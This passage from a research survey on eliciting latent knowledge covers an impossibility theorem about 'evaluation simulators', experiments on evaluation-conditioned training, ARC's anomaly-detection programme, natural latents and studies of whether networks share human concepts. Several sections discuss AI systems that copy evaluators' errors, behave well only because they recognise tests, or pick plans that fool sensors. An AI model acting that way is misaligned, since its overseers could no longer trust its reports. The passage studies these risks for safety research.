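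Proper scoring rules are formulas from statistics that reward forecasters for reporting their real probabilities. They influence a forecaster who wants the reward and will receive it once the outcome is known. But ELK requires an AI to stay honest in use, when nobody may be able to check its answer or reward the AI for it.

In the paper, an agent is *robustly capable* if, after any change to its environment, it adopts the policy that maximises its utility. It can also be robustly capable over a limited set of environments, such as those used in training. If an evaluator judges the agent's answers and makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will copy those mistakes, because matching the evaluator earns the reward. The paper calls such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, which generalises the human simulator.

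The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It states that if a training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two utility functions. Let $Y$ be the true value, $D$ the agent's answer and $E$ the evaluator's. Define

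$$U = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid \text{observations}), \qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = E,$$

and let each be 0 otherwise. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers maximise both functions. Now take an agent that maximises $\tilde{U}$ in every environment. It also does as well as possible by $U$ throughout training, so the strategy may produce it. But where the evaluator is wrong, it gives the wrong answer too.

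Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 computer programs as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. An agent that predicts whether a program is correct and an agent that predicts the engineer's label both match all 1,000 labels. Given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first agent labels it incorrect and the second labels it correct.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The theorem shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent this way, but it doesn't show that they won't get one, or how likely either result is. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents, in the paper's sense that, for all the developers know, training could produce either. A strategy could avoid this indifference by using a penalty that reliably favoured honest agents. Developers might even rely on rewards alone if they knew that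 their training algorithm tended to find honest agents first.

A commenter under *Article review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* asks why a network couldn't learn to report from its world model even if the rewards for honesty are only usually correct. The theorem doesn't rule this out. If the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, an honest network can't earn the highest possible reward, but training doesn't always find the network that earns the most.

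The paper sets ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so an evaluation simulator can arise even without a mismatch. A mismatch would make the problem harder, because it might not be clear what counts as an honest answer about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

### Telling a model who is judging it

Some entrants in ARC's contest suggested training the model on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators and hoping that it would extrapolate to better ones. The developers could number the evaluators in order of care and, after training, ask the model how an evaluator with a higher number than any in the data would answer. ARC objected that the model might just learn how the data depended on the number, and behave badly for numbers outside the data.

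Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, using descriptions instead of numbers. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator or the standard behind the feedback. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training.

In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on slanted political writing. They made 3,240 pairs of prompts and had another model answer each prompt from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one copy of Llama with labels naming the viewpoint, another with no labels, and a third with shuffled labels. They then used the label "UNBIASED" and tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposite political sides. The model trained with correct labels scored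 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for the one trained without labels and 49.4% for the one trained with shuffled labels.

The original Llama model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often. The correct labels therefore recovered slightly less than half of the even-handedness that training on slanted text had removed. Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect, partly because one Claude model wrote the training texts and another graded the outputs, and the grader may have favoured writing similar to the first model's.

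The second experiment used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a user's one-digit sum was right. If the sum was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing with the user, where $s$ measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its level. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and its overall accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. These are averages over nine training runs, and the method worked in only six.

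This is encouraging but doesn't yet address the difficulty in the SmartVault. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the model got more reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it, so training already included evaluators who rewarded the right answer. People can also check a one-digit sum, and the Llama model could produce fairly balanced writing before the experiment began. But no evaluator in training would reward the right answer about tampering that nobody can detect. The model would have to extrapolate from evaluators who miss less and less tampering to one who misses none.

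### Two philosophical objections

One critique of ARC's report argues that no automatic method could safely identify concepts from a limited set of easy examples. Suppose a method guarantees that the reporter it finds never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it answers "yes" in at least one case people haven't labelled. Every such "yes" must be correct, so developers can add the case to the training data and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations help with the next case, the process stops only when it has answered every case correctly.

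Some of those cases would require judgements of value. Imagine that surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs are in perfect order, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. According to the critique, the two cases differ because of what people value about dogs and diamonds. But the training data contained only factual questions, so it is unclear where the information about values would come from. The critique adds that a method that stopped before such cases would also need to know people's values to recognise where to stop.

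One reply is that the method doesn't have to settle ambiguous cases. The reporter could label them ambiguous, and the owner could choose a plan whose result is clear. ARC aims for narrow elicitation, which requires only unambiguous answers. Another reply is that the argument's premises already contain much of its surprising conclusion. If a helpful predictor always exists, even for cases that depend on values, then the information about values may come from the predictors.

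The critique also concedes that it has found no formal contradiction and hasn't shown that the process would reach every case. The rounds could add fewer and fewer cases and never reach the mirror-image dog. The argument seems strongest against a method meant to extend human concepts without limit, and less damaging to a reporter that only has to recognise that someone has stolen a diamond.

The second objection is that truth is too easy to achieve. In logic, an *interpretation* assigns each word in a set of sentences something to refer to, and the sentences are true or false relative to it. Training a translator means looking for an interpretation that connects English words to parts of the predictor and makes the teacher's answers true. Many interpretations could do this. If a green light was on in exactly the training examples where the diamond was in the vault, "the diamond is in the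 vault" could refer to the predictor's variable for the light, and every answer would be true. The translator would report that variable faithfully, but the translator would have the wrong meaning for "diamond".

More varied examples could eliminate coincidences like the green light, and a complexity penalty could discourage contrived interpretations. But a reporter could also work out what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter that does this behaves like a human simulator, so its wrong answers are of a kind already considered. The objection still shows that training a reporter to translate is enough only if the translation is the intended one.

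The critic who raised this objection suggests training the reporter on the work of researchers who study how networks compute, and tracing each concept from its first appearance in the predictor's training. This would create an incentive for the reporter to track the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn the researchers' mistakes.

### ARC's search for explanations

In its later work, ARC also tries to understand how networks produce their outputs. ARC once described its focus as combining formal verification, which proves properties of programs, with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to find explanations of how a network works during training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to improve the training objective. He argues that behavioural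 training can't be set up to penalise a model that behaves well only to earn reward or be deployed.

Christiano thinks the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding explanations isn't much harder than finding the behaviour they explain, which he considers less than 50% likely. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%. His earlier 50% estimate was for a different question, whether a worst-case solution to ELK exists.

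Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), explains what ARC means by a mechanistic estimate. Suppose you want to know whether more numbers up to about a billion have an even or an odd number of prime factors. You score each number +1 for even and −1 for odd, and estimate the average score. If you check 1,000 numbers at random and their scores add up to 40, the sampling estimate is 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another. The unchecked scores are then still expected to add up to zero, so the estimate becomes 40 divided by a billion, or 0.00000004.

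An AI model might behave well in every test because it recognises tests. Sampling relies on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, and ARC wants estimates that don't. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling, on average, for random networks of any design. ARC already has a method that beats sampling on one simple kind of network with random weights, and has started a public contest to improve such methods.

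Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack. Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The structure might also be impossible to find in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it outputs for each input. ARC raised this possibility as an objection to contest entries that tried to recognise a human simulator from its inner workings. ARC's current answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

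*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the part of ARC's programme closest to the SmartVault, would check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. If the predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond because the diamond is there, a forecast that depended on a hacked camera would stand out as an anomaly. Winer writes that nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly postponed it while it works on explaining why networks perform well at all.

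## When is a concept guaranteed to carry over from one model to another?

De Blanc's $\phi$ and ARC's direct translator both depend on the other model containing something to translate. It might not, even if the two models make exactly the same predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting a long series of coin flips. Alice's model is a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and she initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob's model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each flip he imagines drawing a ball at random, with red meaning heads, then putting it back and adding another of the same colour.

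The two models give every possible series of flips the same probability, so no one could tell from the flips which model is right. After seven heads in ten flips, for example, both give heads a probability of 8/12 on the next flip. But Alice's model contains a quantity that never changes, while Bob's contains a collection of balls that grows with every flip.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call this the problem of indeterminacy and credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising it. They add that different people's concepts match surprisingly well in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask what would guarantee such a match.

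### Mediation and redundancy

In their set-up, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. They agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models give the same probability to every combination of values, but they can disagree about anything else. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob explains them with $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could, in principle, work out the value of hers.

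A latent is a *mediator* if it explains all the dependence between the parts, so that they are independent once you know it:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

If you don't know a die's bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely. If you do know it, the earlier rolls don't help you predict the next one, so the bias is said to mediate between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators, since people who build such models usually want them to explain the data fully.

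A latent is *redundant* if each part determines it without help from the other:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Their example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can read off any small patch of the bicycle. The colour is probably not a mediator, because neighbouring patches also share the lines of the frame. The bias of a die is a mediator between rolls, but it is not redundant across them, because a single roll reveals very little about it.

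A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once you know it, observing how the molecules move in one chunk gives you practically no further information about how they move in a distant one.

### Why a natural latent carries over

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. To see why, suppose you knew the value of a mediator for the photograph but still thought the bicycle equally likely to be red or blue. The two patches are independent given the mediator, so half the time one would show a red bicycle and the other a blue one. But both patches always show the same colour, so the mediator must determine the colour.

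Now suppose Alice's latent is natural. Her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers. She doesn't need to know anything else about how his model works.

Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob may use any mediator as his latent, including $X_1$ itself, because once he knows $X_1$, he can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, which makes it redundant. If we didn't also require Alice's latent to be a mediator, a concept that never varies would be guaranteed to carry over, since a constant is a function of any latent.

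If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different names.

If Alice's model is an agent's old ontology and Bob's is its new one, the theorem gives a condition under which an exact translation of a concept must exist. The translation maps Bob's latent to Alice's, just as de Blanc's $\phi$ maps the new states to the old ones. De Blanc's example of an agent with a coin in a sealed box doesn't meet the condition, because no observation reveals which side is up. Temperature roughly meets it, which may help explain why the concept survived the change from caloric theory to molecular theory.

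The theorem is also useful for eliciting latent knowledge because, if Alice is the person and Bob is the AI, only the person's concept has to be natural. The AI's variables can take any form, however strange, as long as they explain the dependence between the observations.

### Two batches of coin flips

Most real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors with *conditional entropy*, $H(Y \mid X)$, which is how much information about $Y$ you are still missing, on average, once you know $X$. The result of a fair coin flip is worth 1 bit. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on the paper, proves the theorem from standard inequalities. For a mediator $\Lambda$ and a redundant latent $\Lambda'$, these give

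$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right is the dependence that remains between the parts once the mediator is known. The other two are the information about $\Lambda'$ that is missing from each part.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the more common side. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Two of the three terms are zero, because the bias is an exact mediator between the batches and the first batch exactly determines its own median. The second batch nearly always has the same median as the first, but it predicts the first median poorly when the bias is close to one half. If every bias is equally likely, there is a 6% chance that the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, where the second batch can leave out up to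 about 1 bit of information about the first median. This suggests an average of roughly 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. The bias therefore determines the first median to within 0.058 bits. The general version of the theorem allows for the same redundancy error in both batches and gives 0.12 bits.

Bob's urn model behaves as the theorem predicts. The contents of the urn after the first batch mediate between the two batches, and Bob can read off the first median by checking which colour is more common, so "this coin favours heads" carries over from Alice's model to his. A bias of exactly 0.6173 doesn't carry over, because 1,000 flips can't determine the bias to four decimal places and nothing in the urn corresponds to that value.

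### What approximation costs

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the parts are independent once you know that shared value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this very demanding condition with two older quantities from information theory. *Gács–Körner common information* is the information that each part determines with certainty. *Wyner common information* is the least information an exact mediator must carry. The mutual information between the parts, which measures how much one tells you about the other, always lies between these two. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

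A little noise makes the three quantities differ. Suppose two observers each see a copy of the same random bit, so that all three quantities equal 1 bit. If a coin toss replaces one of the copies 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner information falls to zero, because neither observer can be certain of what the other sees. If one copy is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, while an exact mediator has to carry at least 0.873 bits.

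The next post in the series, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, asks how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be at the same time. It derives an identity that holds for any latent and any pair of views:

$$I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) = \big[I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2)\big] + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The left side is the information about the concept that each observer could get only from the other's view. The right side is the information in the concept beyond what the views share, plus the dependence between the views that the concept doesn't explain. For two Gaussian measurements that are almost identical, each observer lacks about half a bit of information about an exact mediator. Allowing a little missing information and a little unexplained dependence gives a smaller error, about a fifth of a bit at the best balance.

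The half-bit also appears with dice. If Alice and Bob each have an equally long run of rolls from the same die, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which is worth half a bit however many rolls she started with. But her estimate was already precise, and the extra rolls reduce its uncertainty by only about 30%. Someone who wanted a warm room wouldn't care about an error of this kind in the third decimal place of the temperature. The series's *Introduction* also cautions that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian.

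Disagreement about the observations can do far more damage. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), someone sends a random million-bit message down a channel. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a million billion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. The latents differ by a million bits, yet about 50 bits of evidence would convert either of them to the other's view. This rules out the theorem Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for, that a small divergence between two agents' predictions would mean a small difference between their latents.

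A commenter under the post doubts that this is a defect. Perhaps a small update should be able to change an agent's concepts completely, since a short paper reporting one decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to think about the brain in new terms. That seems to describe ontology shift correctly, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell did find a weaker guarantee. If both agents construct their latents by a particular resampling procedure, the latents can disagree about the observations only up to a limit, which gets looser as the number of variables grows.

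This weakness matters because an agent usually changes its ontology to get better predictions. The exact theorem then applies only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted as well as the new one does. Those parts may include most of what people need for chairs and rooms in ordinary conditions. The theorem is less likely to apply when an AI understands a technology that people don't.

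### A diamond and a picture of a diamond

The SmartVault is a hard test for the theorem. Suppose it has two cameras that always show the same picture. The diamond is in the vault half the time, and the picture is wrong one time in 1,000, whether or not the diamond is there. The picture is then an exact natural latent, because either camera reveals it, and once you know it, looking at one camera gives you no more information about the other. Whether the diamond is there is an approximate natural latent, with errors of 0.011 bits. The theorem correctly implies that the picture and the diamond's presence very nearly determine each other.

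A predictor with a variable for the picture and none for the diamond would also satisfy the theorem. The error of 0.011 bits is an average over ordinary cases, and a guarantee about that average doesn't prevent a search for high-scoring plans from choosing ones that bring about the rare case every time.

Other observations would help to separate the two. If the owner also had a scale under the pedestal and a jeweller's report, the scale and the report would still agree with each other when the picture was wrong, so the picture would no longer explain all the dependence. In the greenhouse, two readings from the same thermometer both depend on the temperature of the sensor, whereas a reading and the condition of the plants both depend on the temperature of the air. But the theorem takes the choice of observations as given, and to choose the right ones, the designers need to have already thought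 of the difference between the sensor and the thing it senses.

Many things people value aren't even approximately redundant. No single letter or phone call is enough to tell you whether a distant friend is well, and a friend who wants to spare you worry may make all of them misleading. People need a reporter mainly for facts that their observations don't reveal, and those facts are the most likely to fail the redundancy condition. A concept that fails it may still be translatable into the AI's model, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

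The existence of a translation also doesn't mean that anyone can find it. "Determines" here ignores how much calculation is needed to get the answer. A chess position determines whether White can force a win, but someone looking at the position may be unable to work out whether White can. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Wentworth adds in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) that an AI would also have to connect its own goals to the shared concept, not just keep track of the concepts people use.

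### Causal models and identifiability

Some related theorems draw conclusions about an agent's world model from what the agent can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have a causal model of it, a result similar to the theorem discussed with the thermostat. This matters for sensors because a sensor's reading and the thing it measures can always agree in ordinary data but respond differently to an intervention. An agent that makes good decisions about the plants both with and without the lamp must in some way represent that warming the thermometer doesn't warm the air.

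The theorem holds however the agent was trained and whatever its architecture, so we can't use it to find where in a network the causal model is, or whether the network's own variables resemble ours. The variables in the recovered model are the ones the theorist used to describe the environment. The theorem also requires the agent to face varied demands. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many different goals, and describes an algorithm for recovering a world model from such an agent. It also shows that an agent that optimises only its immediate outcome needn't learn how its actions change the world.

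Researchers in *causal representation learning* approach Quine's problem by limiting the kinds of model they consider. They call a latent variable *identifiable* if every permitted model that fits the data has the same latent, apart from harmless differences such as its name or scale. In a standard example, two microphones record two people talking at once. If each recording is a weighted sum of two independent voices, and at most one voice has a Gaussian distribution, the recordings determine both voices except for their order and volume. If both are Gaussian, infinitely many pairs of voices fit equally well. When the mixing can be any nonlinear function, the recordings alone aren't enough, so researchers add assumptions or further data, such as data from experiments that change one cause at a time.

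*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) applies this approach to language models. It assumes that latent concepts generate both a text and the word that follows it, and that the data are diverse enough in a technical sense. A network trained to predict the next word then has an internal representation $f(x)$ of the text $x$ that is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

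where the $c_i$ are the possible values of the latent concepts, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector. In other words, the representation is a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. This is more practical than a bare guarantee that a translation exists, because linear functions are easy to learn from examples. But it relies on the assumption about how text arises. The probabilities are also conditional on the text, so if the text is misleading, they may be wrong as well.

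Wentworth and Lorell put strict conditions on Alice's concept and allow Bob almost any model. Identifiability results instead restrict the models, which must both belong to the same family, but can cover concepts that no single observation reveals.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts come in layers. A forest contains trees, for example, and a tree has branches. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) deals with systems of latent variables. Abram Demski's *Condensation* explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the less text fetched in total, the better.

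Suppose questions about fluid mechanics need 30 pages and questions about population dynamics need 25, and both totals include the same 10 pages on differential equations. If everything were in one notebook, the clerk would have to fetch all 45 pages for any question. With a separate notebook for each subject, the clerk would fetch 30 or 25 pages for one subject, but 55 for both. If differential equations have their own notebook with both tags, the clerk fetches 30 pages for fluid mechanics, 25 for population dynamics and 45 for both, which is the minimum in every case. Minimising the pages fetched for any set of questions therefore separates out differential equations as a concept. Ordinary compression wouldn't do this, because it only minimises the 45-page total, regardless of how the pages are organised.

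In the probabilistic version, the observations $X_i$ take the place of the questions and the latents take the place of the notebooks. Let $Y_A$ be the latent that contributes to exactly the observations in the set $A$. For any set $S$ of observations, the cost satisfies

$$\sum_{A \cap S \neq \emptyset} H(Y_A \mid \text{latents above } Y_A) \;\ge\; H(X_S),$$

where the latents above $Y_A$ are those that contribute to everything in $A$ and more. A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every $S$. Eisenstat proved that if two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observations, then each concept in one, taken together with the concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem.

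Condensation has limits similar to those of natural latents. In a perfect condensation, each observation must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it. Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that both theories must assume agreement on a few given variables before they can derive agreement on anything else. Eisenstat has a looser version, in which several observations together may determine a latent, but he writes in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) that it still needs examples that are less artificial. His example has observers who see sums of rolls from various biased dice.

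Eisenstat also doubts that ordinary visual scenes will qualify even for this version. If a tree is much larger than its branches, you can find its position from scattered points in an image without looking at any particular branch. When the sizes are closer, information about the tree mixes with information about the branch.

He expects a weaker kind of agreement in such cases, and illustrates it with a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment. Two people could each summarise the walk by recording the point's position at a few times and filling in the details between them. If they chose different times, none of their variables (the recorded positions) would match exactly, but a few neighbouring variables from one person would give a good estimate of any variable from the other. A goal about one variable could then still carry over to a new model, as a goal about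 several of the new model's variables.

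## Do trained networks form the concepts people use?

Theorems about natural latents give conditions under which a concept must carry over between two models. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks organise the world as people do. In an early experiment, *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) looked for categories that two language models, ELMo and BERT, had formed without being told any. They trained a small classifier on each network's internal activity to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase named an entity. The classifier had to sort phrases into unlabelled groups before answering, so a familiar category among the groups probably came from the network.

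ELMo had a clear group for people. BERT grouped people with countries and nationalities but separated out dates. Both models split off small numbers, up to about seven, and grouped them with words like "first" and "second".

When the classifier learned from human labels instead, it recovered the human categories from BERT with a score of 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for the unlabelled groups. So a network can contain most of the information needed to make a human distinction, as BERT did for people and countries, even when that distinction isn't the most natural way to divide up its representation.

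### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. If the hypothesis is right, translating between two capable models should be fairly easy.

A network represents each image or sentence as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The axes of two networks' spaces have nothing to do with each other, so Huh and colleagues compared which points lie close together. For each of $n$ items, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and measured the overlap:

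$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

If two of the ten nearest neighbours of a harbour photograph are the same in both networks, that photograph scores 0.2.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models Wikipedia images and the language models the captions. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from different material. But the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

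They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of seeing both together and $c$ is a constant. If boats and harbours occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $\log 4 + c$. Now suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for images as for captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

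Real images and captions don't match up this neatly. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They also think systems built for one narrow task may not converge. They suggest that when AI systems do come to resemble people, it may be partly because researchers prefer to build human-like systems.

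### What the similarity scores measure

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two sources of error. On many measures, networks that represent each item with more numbers look more similar, even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

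To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the similarity each time. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

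In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the shared neighbours show only coarse agreement. The original comparison used 1,024 images, so the nearest neighbours of a car may simply be the few other vehicles in the set. With millions of images, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in similar tests.

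When the neighbourhood was always 1% of the set, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models. Recent models that were stronger on tests of reasoning and knowledge didn't agree more with the vision model, though the old trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary language prediction.

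Networks still disagree about distances under a more careful comparison. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they moved from comparing neighbours to comparing overall similarity. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measure is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links the two networks share. This measure also generally rose with the models' capacity, so the convergence isn't limited to close neighbours.

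They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two networks agreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the rescaled lengths, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. As they lowered $\tau$, agreement weakened and the trend with capacity flattened. Some weakening was inevitable because the stricter tests require almost exact equality. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau = 1$ but 0.00007 when $\tau = 0.01$.

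Coarse agreement may not be enough for someone who wants to attach a goal to a network's concept. The SmartVault's owner needs a model that distinguishes a diamond from a good forgery, and the two would have similar representations. Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement at that level of detail, but they compared images with text, and two models that were both given video of the vault might agree more. All three studies compare networks with one another, so they don't show whether any network's concepts are similar to people's.

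### Comparing networks with people

Psychologists often study concepts with an odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, say a lion, a banjo and a car, and picks the one least like the others. Random guessing would match another person's choice a third of the time. A public collection contains 4.7 million such choices, covering 1,854 objects.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used this collection to study VGG-16, a network that classifies images. For any three images, they took the two that the network represented most similarly and treated the third as its odd one out. They looked for a short list of properties that could predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The properties that predicted people's choices mostly concerned what things are, such as food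 or technology. More of the network's properties concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mix of appearance and meaning. The network could sort images into human categories very well, but it apparently relied on different properties than people do.

Vision models also have trouble with the broadest categories. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that one model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. When asked to pick the odd one out of three images from very different categories, models made the same choice as people 36% to 57% of the time, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time.

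In the same study, the researchers adjusted one model to fit human choices, used it to label a large new set of images, and trained other models on the labels. Agreement on broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%, which is higher than the agreement among people because the target was the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give. The models also became better at classifying unfamiliar images, so making their concepts more human didn't reduce performance in this case.

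Making models larger seems a less reliable way to get human concepts. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size and design of vision models had essentially no effect on their agreement with people, while the training data and objective had a much larger effect.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 properties each and checked which properties recurred across models. A model's size didn't predict how many of its properties were widely shared, but its training task mattered. Among networks of identical design, those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most widely shared properties, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the fewest.

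The more widely shared properties were also easier for people to understand. Volunteers found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared properties, but in only 4% of the most shared. This is encouraging for ontology identification because it suggests that people would often recognise the concepts that most networks form. However, the shared properties weren't noticeably more important than the others in explaining which images a model treated as similar. Someone who inspected only the recognisable properties could therefore miss much of what the model relied on.

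Language models do fairly well on comparisons of this sort. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, some of which could also process images. A set of 66 properties could summarise the choices. These properties were mostly interpretable, and were similar but not identical to people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts derived from language models predict people's choices less well than people predict one another's.

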